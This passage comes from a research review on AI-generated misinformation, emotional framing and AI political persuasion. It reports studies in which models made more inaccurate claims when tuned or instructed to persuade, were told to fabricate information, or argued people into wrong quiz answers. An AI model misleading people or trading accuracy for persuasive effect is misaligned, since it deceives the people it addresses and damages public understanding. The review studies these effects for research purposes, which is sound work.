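Negative posts had the most reposts, and AI-generated posts were less often negative. Weighting each row by how common its tone was in each group shows that the difference in tone alone would give AI-generated posts about 2% fewer reposts than the others. They had 16% more, so something other than tone must account for their extra reposts.

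The table also gives some support to the belief that emotion helps falsehoods spread, since both positive and negative posts had more reposts than neutral ones. This differs from the older study of Twitter rumours, where false stories with more positive replies spread further, but that study scored replies instead of posts. The advantage of negative posts depends on the measure, as they had 12% more likes than neutral ones but about 10% fewer impressions.

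These estimates mostly describe falsehoods without AI content, which made up 93% of the data. The model uses the same multiplier for the effect of negative tone on reposts whether or not a post is AI-generated, so it cannot show whether emotion helps AI-generated falsehoods in particular. Drolsbach and colleagues could test this by letting the effect of tone differ between the two groups.

### A larger collection of images and videos

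*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared pictures only with other pictures, which removes one difference between the groups. It used CONVEX, a collection of 152,266 pairs of notes and posts from January 2021 to January 2026, and sorted the posts into three types: real images or videos with a misleading caption, edited ones and AI-generated ones. AI-generated content made up 16% of the image pairs and 13% of the video pairs.

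The researchers counted a post as viral if its combined reposts, likes and replies put it in the top 1% for that month. They divided each type's share of viral posts by its share of all posts, so a result of 1 means that the type was as common among viral posts as among all posts.

| Type | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| Edited | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| Real, with a misleading caption | 0.91 | 0.97 |

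If 16 of every 100 image posts are AI-generated, a ratio of 1.56 means that about 25 of every 100 viral image posts are too.

However, this measure adds likes and reposts together, and likes probably dominate it, since posts in Drolsbach and colleagues' data had about seven likes for every repost. A "viral" post in CONVEX is therefore a popular one, but it may not have been reposted widely.

Chrysidis and colleagues also measured the balance between likes and more active responses. They put reposts, replies and likes on a common scale, where 0 is the month's average and 1 is one standard deviation above it, and calculated

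$$E = z_{\text{reposts}} + z_{\text{replies}} - 2z_{\text{likes}}$$

AI-generated posts usually had lower scores than real images and videos with misleading captions, so their popularity depended more on likes. A post can have a low score and still get more reposts than average. For example, a post that is 1 standard deviation above average for likes and 0.5 above average for both reposts and replies scores $0.5 + 0.5 - 2$, or −1.

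CONVEX supports the finding that AI-generated falsehoods attract a lot of attention, but it is weaker evidence that people share them more. The comparison did not control for the poster's follower count or the post's topic, and the researchers did not measure tone. They also included notes that never got enough agreement to be shown publicly, so some of the posts may not be misleading.

### Other reasons AI-generated posts may do well

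Novelty and visual appeal could explain why these posts spread. In Drolsbach and colleagues' data, posts with images had 30% more reposts than posts without media, and posts with videos had 46% more. The model controlled for whether a post had an image but not for how striking the image was, so it treated a picture of an imaginary Netflix restaurant the same as a blurry screenshot. AI lets people make exactly the picture they think will attract attention, which could help a post spread even if nobody cares how the picture was made.

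Entertainment may also help explain the spread. *The Meme Is the Message*, a study of 239,526 Instagram images from the 2024 US election, found that being a meme predicted engagement better than being AI-generated, and that AI-generated memes had an additional advantage. Drolsbach and colleagues controlled for broad topics such as entertainment and satire, but a meme about an election could still be classified as politics.

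The believability ratings also fit the idea that people share these posts for fun. Gemma 3 rated 77% of AI-generated posts as low in believability, compared with 62% of the others, and posts with medium believability had about 11% fewer reposts than those with low believability. But unconvincing fakes are easier for volunteers to recognise as AI, so convincing ones may be missing from the AI group.

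Paid visibility could also matter. X Premium subscribers get a blue tick and priority in replies and searches. Chen, Ye and colleagues found that 83% of the accounts most successful at spreading AI-generated images were subscribers. In Corsi and colleagues' data, 57% of those who shared AI content had a tick, and their median views per follower were 20% higher than other people's. Drolsbach and colleagues controlled for verification but counted only 4% of the accounts behind AI-generated posts as verified. That is so low that their measure probably missed most subscribers. If so, subscriptions could explain part of the 12% advantage in impressions.

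The way volunteers choose which posts to write notes on could make AI posts appear to spread further than others even if they don't. Suppose AI jokes and political lies spread equally well, with half of each getting 100 reposts and half getting 1,900. If volunteers write notes on all the political lies, because they seem dangerous, but only on the popular AI jokes, the political lies will average 1,000 reposts and the AI jokes with notes 1,900. Controlling for topic and harmfulness reduces this problem but can't remove it if volunteers still treat similar posts differently.

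Volunteers seem slower to respond to AI content. In CONVEX, the median time to the first note was 11.7 hours for AI-generated images and 9.4 hours for real images with misleading captions. AI-generated posts may therefore spread slightly longer before readers see a correction. The effect is probably small because, according to ISD, posts get most of their views in the first few hours.

To avoid bias from which posts get notes, researchers would need to sample posts before anyone knew how popular they would become. Comparing posts by the same person would not remove this bias.

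### AI images with and without a false claim

Drolsbach and colleagues studied only misleading posts, so they could not test whether AI images help falsehoods more than truths. Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil came closer in *When GenAI Meets Fake News* (2025), using software to label 5,660 posts from five Reddit communities as misinformation, AI-generated, both or neither. The average score is Reddit's measure of votes, and the cascade size is the number of posts linked by a shared image or a repost.

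| Label | Average score of a post | Average cascade size |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation only | 35,567 | 2.58 |
| AI-generated only | 1,809 | 5.13 |
| Both | 22,991 | 26.96 |

Misinformation that involved AI averaged fewer votes but much larger cascades than misinformation that did not. The communities ranged from r/politics to r/deepfakes, and the averages do not control for their different sizes or interests. The misinformation labels also agreed with human judgement only about 80% of the time, so the table is weak evidence for any effect of AI.

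Chauhan and colleagues also report that cascades with both labels were by far the deepest, at an average of 25.96 steps, but this adds nothing to the result for size. When they had no direct record of who reposted whom, they linked each post to the one immediately before it, which turns a cascade into a single chain. In all three groups, the average depth is exactly one less than the average size, as it would be if every cascade were a chain.

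### Emotions that a tone label misses

Even on X, the finding that tone does not explain the advantage applies only to tone labelled as positive, negative or neutral. These labels cannot separate anger from sadness, and the puffer jacket picture might count as neutral even if it makes people laugh. AI-generated images could therefore spread further because they provoke stronger emotions, without being more positive or negative than other posts.

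The label also describes the post, not the viewer's reaction. OPB's *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season* (2024) reports that a probably AI-generated picture of a crying child holding a puppy in a boat received millions of views on X after Hurricane Helene. The picture is sad, but many who responded were Republicans eager to criticise the Biden administration's response to the disaster. Some viewers may have shared it out of pity and others out of anger at the government, but a count of reposts doesn't separate the two.

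## Experiments that vary the emotion in AI-made content

Experiments that keep the claim the same and change only the emotion can separate the effect of emotion from that of the subject, the picture or the person who posted it, which a count of reposts on X can't do. Language models make such experiments much cheaper because they can rewrite hundreds of texts in any tone. Most of the experiments so far have measured reasoning, convincingness or felt emotion, and only a few have included questions about sharing.

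### Adding emotion to bad arguments

Chen and colleagues applied their four ways of adding emotion, described in the first section, to arguments that contain a logical fallacy. They took short arguments from educational websites and used the five most common fallacies in the collection. The examples here are invented.

| Fallacy | Example |
|---|---|
| Faulty generalisation | My uncle ate bread from the fridge and fell ill, so it makes everyone ill. |
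| Attack on the person | The doctor who calls fridge bread safe is greedy, so it can't be safe. |
| Appeal to popularity | Everyone I know keeps bread out of the fridge, so the fridge must ruin it. |
| False cause | I put my bread in the fridge and then my liver got worse, so the bread did it. |
| Circular claim | Bread from the fridge is unhealthy because it is bad for you. |

In the first stage, eight models from 2024 and 2025 rewrote 25 such arguments. The models came from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini), Meta (Llama 3.3), Alibaba (two sizes of Qwen3) and DeepSeek (two models). For each rewrite, the researchers asked for one of six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, enjoyment, sadness or surprise. This produced 3,840 texts, and people judged 200 of them, 25 from each model.

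The models raised the emotional appeal of the argument in 94% of cases and kept the fallacy intact in 89%. But in 74% of cases, people saw a different emotion in the text from the one the model was supposed to add.

### When readers see or feel a different emotion

A match in 26% of cases is not much better than the 17% expected from picking one of the six emotions at random. Some of the mismatch comes from the judges, who often disagreed about the emotion in a text (a kappa of 0.306). When two students repeated the judgements, the match ranged from 23% to 53% depending on the model. These models were far more reliable at making a text emotional than at conveying a particular emotion, though newer models may do better.

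The gap is wider between the emotion in the text and the emotion readers felt. In the main experiment, people named the emotion they felt most strongly after reading each argument. In almost half of all ratings they felt none, though only a fifth of the arguments were unemotional originals. Sadness was the most common emotion and fear the least common.

This mismatch can make an emotion look weaker than it is. Suppose that feeling afraid raises a person's chance of sharing a post by 20 percentage points, but that the fearful wording frightens only one extra reader in four. The fearful version will then get only 5 points more sharing on average. If the researcher has also asked readers what they felt, she can try to recover the effect of fear itself:

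$$\frac{\text{difference in sharing}}{\text{difference in the proportion who feel afraid}} = \frac{5}{0.25} = 20 \text{ points}$$

The calculation assumes that the wording affects sharing only through fear. This is a strong assumption, because the lunchbox sentence in the bread example might also make the post more vivid.

### Emotional arguments and missed fallacies

For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues dropped vivid language, which often changed the reasoning, and kept the best model from each of the four families. They chose 200 original arguments and had models write four emotional versions of each, for a total of 1,000 arguments including the originals. Three people rated each argument without knowing which emotion the model had aimed for. The raters were native English speakers in the US or UK with higher education.

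Raters either picked one of the five fallacies or answered "none". The researchers scored their answers with the F1 measure, which penalises both missed fallacies and false alarms. Suppose there are 40 appeals to popularity, and raters correctly identify 20 of them but also give that label to 10 other arguments. Their precision is 20/30 and their recall is 20/40, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.67 \times 0.50}{0.67 + 0.50} \approx 0.57$$

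The final score averages F1 over the types of fallacy. The table also gives convincingness, in standard deviations above or below each rater's own average.

| Version | Score for naming the fallacy | Convincingness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.563 | −0.031 |
| With a mental picture | 0.505 | 0.012 |
| With loaded words | 0.473 | −0.072 |
| With a personal story | 0.468 | 0.096 |

The emotional versions averaged about 0.48, 14.5% below the originals. Chen and colleagues call loaded words the most harmful method because it produced the lowest score for three of the four models, but personal stories lowered scores just as much on average.

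Emotion may not explain the whole effect. The experiment had no unemotional rewrites for comparison, so it can't rule out that any rewriting by a model would make the fallacies harder to name. A rewrite that accidentally changed the reasoning would also lower the score, because a rater who correctly judged the new reasoning would be marked wrong.

Chen and colleagues checked whether longer texts hid the fallacy better. Instead, scores fell less when the model had added more words (a correlation of 0.62). But they calculated this after grouping the texts by added length, which left only about eight points, so a correlation of that size could easily be chance. Personal stories, which added a whole sentence, also don't fit the pattern.

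Raters were also slightly less likely to see any fallacy in the emotional versions, calling about 86% of them fallacious, compared with about 91% of the originals. Since every argument was fallacious, this could mean that emotion made people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones, or just more lenient towards all arguments. Telling which would require testing sound arguments too, just as measuring discernment requires true headlines as well as false ones.

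### Little change in how convincing the arguments were

The emotional versions were only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing than the originals, although their fallacies were harder to name. If a rater's scores typically vary by about one point, that is 0.04 points on the 1-to-5 scale.

The arguments were probably too weak for this to be a good test of persuasion. Their average rating was 1.67, and 59% of all ratings were the lowest possible, "not convincing at all". Readers may react differently to an emotional version of an argument they already find plausible.

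Personal stories made the arguments about 0.13 standard deviations more convincing than the originals. Loaded words made them slightly less convincing, even though they also made the fallacy harder to name. A reader can be put off by a phrase like "deadly fridge bread" and still be unable to say what is wrong with the logic.

### The emotions readers reported

The next table groups the results by the emotion each rater felt.

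| Emotion the rater felt | Score for naming the fallacy | Convincingness compared with no emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.528 | Higher |
| Anger | 0.501 | Lower |
| Surprise | 0.464 | Similar |
| Disgust | 0.461 | Lower |
| None | 0.437 | – |
| Sadness | 0.337 | Higher |
| Fear | 0.283 | Higher |

Enjoyment, sadness and fear were associated with convincingness about 0.3 standard deviations above average. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because enjoyment makes people more open to an argument while leaving them able to examine it, whereas fear and sadness make them examine it less.

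As in the Romanian experiment, the researchers assigned only the texts at random, so these results are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. Someone who notices that an argument is an unfair attack on a doctor may get angry because she noticed. Someone who misses the flaw in an argument about liver damage has more reason to be afraid. The subject could also explain the correlations, if arguments about illness frighten people and happen to contain fallacies that are harder to name.

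The differences in the scores are also uncertain. Fear differed from no emotion (p = 0.023) and from enjoyment (p = 0.012), but seven categories allow 21 pairwise comparisons, so one or two results this strong could occur by chance. Fear was also the rarest feeling, so its score is based on the fewest ratings.

The experiment did not measure sharing, and convincingness is a poor substitute for it. Readers who felt angry found the arguments less convincing. But in the Chinese experiments reported by the news site PsyPost, anger lowered the threshold for sharing. People might therefore share an argument that angers them even if they don't find it convincing.

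A fallacious argument can also have a true conclusion. "Everyone I know says bread goes stale faster in the fridge, so it does" is a bad argument for a true claim. The results therefore show how well people spot bad reasoning, which is only part of what they need to reject a false claim.

### Raising and lowering the emotion in ordinary arguments

Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, took most of their arguments from debates in the British and German parliaments, and the rest from an online debate portal and a set of arguments people had written in German. They did not choose the arguments for their fallacies. They formed 250 pairs, each with one emotional and one unemotional argument for the same side of an issue.

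GPT-4o then made the emotional argument calmer, the calm one more emotional, or both. Five people compared each pair and said which argument was more convincing and which stirred stronger emotions in them. Their answers confirmed that GPT-4o had changed felt emotion in the intended direction. Other raters gave the rewrites an average of 4.5 out of 5 for keeping the original content.

Chen and Eger checked whether a rater's preference within a pair of arguments changed after the rewriting. Raters never compared an argument directly with its own rewrite, because the researchers did not want to make the emotional difference obvious. People may have fixed opinions about whether emotion ought to count.

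It stayed the same in 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the source of the arguments. When it did change, the result varied:

- In the parliamentary debates, emotion helped an argument more often than it hurt, by an average of 8 percentage points.
- On the debate portal, it helped and hurt about equally often (around 18% each).
- In the other German arguments, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%. Chen and Eger suggest that these topics called for facts.

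An unchanged preference doesn't prove that emotion had no effect. If one argument is much better than the other, emotion could improve the weaker one considerably without making it the preferred one.

The way the method counts changes also makes the balance between helping and hurting hard to interpret. All the rewrites narrow the difference in emotion between the emotional argument and the calm one. A rater who first preferred the emotional argument can only keep or weaken that preference, and any weakening counts as evidence that emotion helps. For a rater who first preferred the calm argument, any change counts as evidence that emotion hurts.

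Suppose emotion has no effect, but raters change their minds about 20% of pairs because they are unsure. If they first preferred the emotional argument in 70% of pairs and the calm one in 30%, emotion will appear to help in 14% of cases and hurt in 6%. This 8-point gap is the same as the average for the parliamentary debates. Showing some raters the original pair twice would reveal how often they change their minds when the arguments stay the same.

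Chen and Eger didn't distinguish between emotions, so their results could hide opposite effects. An earlier study they cite, by Greschner and Klinger, found that joy and pride were associated with more convincing arguments and anger with less convincing ones. This matches what Chen and colleagues found for felt enjoyment and anger.

The same paper gives a reason to be careful about replacing human raters with models. Eleven models produced roughly the same overall pattern as people, with unchanged preferences in about 48% to 68% of cases. But they were poor at predicting what people thought of a particular pair or how emotion changed that opinion, with F1 scores between 0.32 and 0.49 on three-answer tasks.

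### A news article in an extreme tone

In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 rewrite a real news article about American emergency managers who expected little help from the federal disaster agency. The four versions were either neutral or extreme in tone, and either balanced or one-sided. Forty-five people read each version, and another 45 read the original.

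The table gives average felt emotion on a scale from 1 to 5, before readers learned that a model had rewritten the article.

| Emotion | Original | Neutral, balanced | Extreme, balanced | Neutral, one-sided | Extreme, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 2.62 | 3.07 | 3.36 | 2.80 | 3.36 |
| Anxiety | 2.84 | 3.07 | 3.40 | 3.20 | 3.53 |
| Anger | 2.93 | 3.02 | 3.51 | 3.24 | 3.18 |
| Surprise | 3.73 | 3.56 | 3.82 | 3.56 | 3.02 |

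Both extreme versions caused significantly more disgust than the original, and the one-sided extreme version also caused more anxiety. The differences in anger were not statistically significant.

However, even the neutral rewrites caused somewhat more disgust and anxiety than the original. The fairest test of tone compares an extreme version with the neutral version with the same balance. On that test, the extreme tone added 0.29 or 0.56 points of disgust instead of 0.74, and none of these comparisons was significant. With 45 readers per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

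The extreme tone barely affected trust. Before readers knew about the AI rewriting, trust averaged 5.38 out of 7 for the original and 5.42 to 5.44 for the extreme versions. According to the paper's summary, extreme sentiment lowered trust and disclosing the AI's role modestly improved it, but in the detailed results, trust fell by about 0.26 points after disclosure.

The answers may also be unreliable. Khatiwada and colleagues discarded 115 of the 225 sets of written comments, some of which were irrelevant, copied or apparently AI-generated, but kept those people's ratings. Careless ratings would tend to hide real differences between versions.

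The experiment did not include a false version of the article, and the paper reports no results on sharing. It does suggest that changing an article's tone can change what readers feel without making them trust it less. Readers may therefore not recognize an emotional falsehood by its tone, although this article was about disaster relief, a subject on which they might expect strong feelings.

### Negative pictures and willingness to share

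*Domain-specific emotional effects of deepfakes on news-sharing behaviour* reports two experiments, with 487 and 479 people, that measured willingness to share news shown with AI-generated pictures. The researchers kept the invented news story the same and changed how negative the picture was. In the bread example, they could pair the liver claim with a picture of either a child in hospital or an ordinary loaf.

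Negative pictures made people more willing to share political stories but not entertainment stories. In the second experiment, replacing a negative picture with a less negative one made people less willing to share political stories, even if they had been inclined to share them.

A poster in *IC2S2 2024* describes the method for what appears to be the same work as Ichikawa, Chen and Sasahara (2026). In the first experiment, Americans saw a story with two pictures, one negative and one neutral, and chose which they would prefer to share. This measures which picture people prefer for a story, but they may prefer the negative one even for a story they would never post.

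The second experiment showed the pictures one after the other, which is closer to a real decision about sharing. But people who give an unusually high answer the first time tend to give a lower one the second time, whatever the picture. Ichikawa and colleagues also replaced neutral pictures with negative ones. Comparing the two directions helps separate the effect of the picture from this tendency.

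The entertainment results are less settled. According to the poster, replacing a negative picture with a neutral one made the people most willing to share entertainment stories even more willing. *Survey Experiment on News Sharing Behavior Generated by AI* (2024), apparently an earlier account, reports that less emotional pictures could reduce sharing in both politics and entertainment. The three accounts seem to describe the same research, so their agreement about politics doesn't count as three separate confirmations.

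These results are the best experimental evidence that emotion in AI-made content increases sharing. They are consistent with the data from X, where negative misleading posts got more reposts than neutral ones. But the experiments tested pictures, not text, and they can't show whether anger, fear or sadness made the difference. All the stories were invented, so the experiments also can't show whether negative pictures increase sharing of false stories more than true ones.

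Research on other deepfakes suggests why entertainment may work differently. In *Deepfakes' Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact*, Kang and Valadez (2025) combined 24 experiments with 20,685 participants in total and found that deepfakes heightened people's emotions. In *Motivations for (Not) Sharing Deepfakes on Social Media*, 1,035 Americans each watched one of ten popular deepfakes. Most would not share it, because it had little personal relevance. Those who would share it mostly wanted to enjoy it and entertain others, and a gloomier picture is unlikely to help them do either.

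### AI-written and human-written falsehoods

An older experiment compared people's willingness to share human-written and AI-written falsehoods, but did not vary emotion. Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024), in *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, showed 988 Americans ten false COVID-19 claims that had circulated online and ten that GPT-4 had written in 2023. Participants did not know that the claims were false or that GPT-4 had written some of them.

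| Response | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the claim accurate | 49.6% | 36.3% |
| Would share it | 11.59% | 11.94% |

People believed the AI-written claims less often but were just as willing to share them. Across all answers, belief and willingness to share had a correlation of only 0.162.

The lower belief in GPT-4's claims may have more to do with their content than with how they were written. The researchers asked only for an incorrect statement about COVID-19, and one of the claims GPT-4 produced was that the virus spreads only in cold weather or places with low humidity. The human-written claims were different and had already drawn fact-checkers' attention. In an earlier study by Spitale and colleagues, however, people were more likely to believe false tweets written by GPT-3 than false tweets written by people.

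We can learn little from GPT-4's plain statements about what happens when somebody asks a model for an emotional falsehood. Bashardoust and colleagues could have tested this by having GPT-4 write a neutral and a frightening version of each human-written claim.

### Truth, emotion and AI authorship in one experiment

Searches found no experiment from 2026 or earlier that varied truth, emotion and AI authorship together and measured sharing. The closest study, *Good news or bad news?* (Wang, Jin and Li, 2025), varied truth and valence but used existing headlines. Fifty-three high-school students in China rated their willingness to share 20 true and 20 false headlines, with each set split evenly between positive and negative.

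The students were more willing to share positive headlines than negative ones, whether the headlines were true or false. Wang and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate the students' general readiness to share from their ability to favour true headlines. If $H$ is the proportion of true headlines that a student would share and $F$ the proportion of false ones, the two measures are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

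where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 69% becomes about 0.5). A higher $d'$ means better discernment, and a lower $c$ means more readiness to share anything. Suppose a student would share 50% of true and 31% of false negative headlines, and 69% of true and 50% of false positive ones. Her $d'$ is 0.5 in both cases, but $c$ falls from 0.25 to −0.25. She shares more positive headlines of both kinds and is no worse at telling them apart.

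Valence had a significant effect on $c$ in the experiment. This matches outcome A in the bread example, except that the emotion that increased sharing was positive. However, the positive and negative headlines told different stories, so the students may have preferred the positive ones for reasons other than their emotional tone. For example, one true positive headline was about a son who had cared for his sick mother for 12 years, and a false negative one accused a kindergarten teacher of drugging a pupil.

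A full experiment would need eight kinds of post: true and false claims, each in neutral and emotional wording, written by a person and by a model. It could test whether emotional wording helps false claims more than true ones, and whether that difference is larger when a model writes the post.

The second test needs much more data, because it compares all eight groups at once. Suppose about 12% of people would share a typical post, as in the COVID-19 experiment, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points. If all the answers are independent, the number needed in each group is roughly

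$$n = \frac{k \times 0.12 \times 0.88}{(0.05/2.8)^2}$$

where $k$ is the number of groups in the comparison. Testing whether emotion favours falsehoods in AI-written posts involves four groups and takes about 5,300 answers in total. Testing whether the effect is larger for AI-written posts than for human-written ones takes about 21,200. Answers from the same person, or about the same claim, tend to be alike, so the real numbers would be higher. That is still within reach, since Bashardoust and colleagues collected 19,760 accuracy ratings for €1,536.

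## Facts, stories and accuracy in AI political persuasion

In the largest experiments on what makes AI persuasive, models changed people's political opinions most when they gave a lot of facts, or statements that sounded like facts, so emotion may not be the main factor. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. They tested 19 models, from a very small version of Alibaba's Qwen to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, on 707 political issues.

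Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for one side, and rated their agreement again. The average chat lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers compared these participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive chat.

### Eight ways to persuade

The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions:

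- **Information:** present a lot of facts and evidence.
- **Storytelling:** share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative.
- **Moral reframing:** connect the position to the person's own moral values.
- **Deep canvassing:** draw out the person's views and listen before arguing.
- **Norms:** show that other people agree, especially similar or important ones.
- **Debate:** combine techniques from debates in the British parliament.
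- **Free choice:** use any or none of these strategies.
- **No strategy:** simply be as persuasive as possible.

Instructing the model to use information worked best, shifting opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for no strategy. The second-best instruction beat no strategy by only 1.37 points, so storytelling must have been at least 0.9 points less persuasive than information. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than no strategy. Having the conversation at all still mattered more than the choice of instruction, since a model with no strategy achieved almost four fifths of the best result.

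None of the eight instructions asked for anger or fear, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure emotion in the messages or in the participants. Storytelling comes closest to an emotional appeal, but stories can be calm, and a statistic about cancer deaths can frighten people. The experiment therefore shows that asking for facts works better than asking for stories, but not that calm messages work better than emotional ones.

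In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had GPT-4.1 use either factual or emotional appeals to try to change the views of 1,992 Americans on housing. They analysed whether a warning protects people, not which kind of appeal is more persuasive. Across this study and a second one, telling people that a model may try to persuade them and may present information selectively reduced the change in their opinions by about 48%. The reduction did not differ detectably between topics, warnings or kinds of appeal, so there is no sign that a warning protects people only from emotional appeals.

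### Counting the claims

To find out why the information instruction worked, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out every checkable factual claim. It found 466,769 in about 91,000 conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers.

Instructions that led the AI to make more claims also tended to make it more persuasive. Each extra claim was associated with a shift of 0.30 points, and the correlation was 0.76, with an extremely wide interval of 0.05 to 0.99. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions.

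Hackenburg and colleagues also looked at the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive. These shifted opinions by 15.9 points and contained 22.1 claims, compared with 9.4 points and 5.6 claims for the average condition. If each claim really adds 0.30 points, the 16.5 extra claims account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points.

The researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of factual claims. A model instructed to sound well informed may also write longer or more confident messages, and either could explain why people are persuaded. A better test would give participants messages of the same length and tone with different numbers of factual claims.

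Persuasion also depends on trust in the source. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT corrected people's misconceptions about economic policy. The correction was 28% smaller among people who had seen a short message saying that the model was biased against their party.

Hackenburg and colleagues reasoned that if facts are what persuade, AI could beat even elite human persuaders, because it can produce so many facts almost instantly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI did beat its human opponents, who included four world champion debaters. That result fits the explanation, but AI could have won for other reasons.

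### More persuasion, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted scores above 50 as accurate, and 19% of claims did not meet that threshold.

The information instruction lowered the share of accurate claims in the most persuasive models. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with the information instruction and 78% with the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment, and 72% and 82% in another.

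Changes to the models themselves often had a similar drawback. The table shows three of these changes. In the second, a separate model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that one.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |
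| Picking the reply predicted to persuade most (Llama 3.1) | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Training on past persuasive conversations (Llama 3.1) | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |

The last row shows that the cost isn't automatic, although that method improved accuracy without making the models detectably more persuasive.

This trade-off is not evidence that lies persuade better than truths. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). One plausible explanation is that a model that has to keep producing claims runs out of good ones. In the 500 conversations, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. Each conversation had roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims instead of 0.9, but also about 15.5 accurate ones instead of 4.7, so the accurate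 claims could account for all the extra persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether fabrication makes AI more persuasive by telling the largest Llama model to make up information. It did not become more persuasive, with an estimated change of -0.73 points. But this was a weak test of the effect of lying, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. If each conversation contained ten claims, that would be one more inaccurate claim for every four conversations. A comparison of all the experimental conditions provides better evidence. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive.

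### Voters in three countries

Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed preferences by more than political video adverts usually do. In the US, about six minutes of conversation moved people by up to almost four points on a 100-point scale, according to Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

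Facts and evidence, such as arguments about policy, were again more persuasive than talk about the candidates' personalities. The models made some inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. Nature Asia reports that in all three countries, models supporting the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims.

These results concern preferences for candidates rather than belief in particular claims, so they do not show how many people came away believing something false. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Orchinik and Rand's results suggest that knowing this could have reduced the effects.

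### Arguing for the wrong answer

Political opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so they are a poor way to compare true messages with false ones. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz instead. Each question had two possible answers, and a persuader argued for the right or wrong one in a live chat. The persuader was either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when people chose the answer they were arguing for.

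| Persuader argued for | People who chose that answer, with Claude | People who chose that answer, with a human |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Claude beat the human persuaders both when it argued for the right answer and when it argued for the wrong one, and its lead was larger for the wrong answer. The researchers' analysis of the language suggests that Claude did better because it expressed more conviction, which a writer can do in a calm tone.

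Many people would have chosen the right answer anyway, so the large gap between the rows doesn't show that truth persuades better. If people working alone got 70% of the questions right, Claude would have raised the share of right answers by 18.6 percentage points when it argued for the truth (88.6 minus 70), and the share of wrong answers by 15.7 points when it argued for a falsehood (45.7 minus 30). The advantage from arguing for the truth would then be only 2.9 points.

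Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested more directly whether truth has an advantage. In four experiments, people answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were the same size. They then discussed five of their answers with an advisor, usually an AI model.

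On the first four questions, the advisor argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the person. Only some people learned the correct answer after each discussion. The table shows how often GPT-4.5 persuaded people on the fifth question in the first three experiments.

| GPT-4.5's record | Unsure, told the answers | Unsure, not told | Sure and correct, told the answers | Sure and correct, not told |
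|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | – | – |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

People who were told the answers learned to distrust a model that kept getting things wrong, but people who were not told showed no such learning. Even when they had been sure of a correct answer, a model that had been wrong four times in a row talked them out of it 48% of the time. This is no evidence that a bad record makes a model more persuasive, because the two groups had only 97 students in total and the difference between 48% and the other group's 38% could easily be chance.

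The students had no financial reason to answer correctly and may not have cared much about billiard balls. People may defend their political views harder.

### When truth has an advantage

Jones and colleagues then pooled the discussions in which the model disagreed with the person and the model's record could not distort the comparison. Models persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. Nearly all of the difference came from people who were confident at the start. They estimate that arguing for the truth gave models an advantage of about 1 percentage point with people who were 50% confident in their original answer, and 17 points with people who were 90% confident.

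This protects people only on topics they already know something about. Most readers have never thought about whether refrigerated bread affects the liver, so they would have little basis for rejecting the false claim. People's confidence is also an unreliable guide to whether they are right, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

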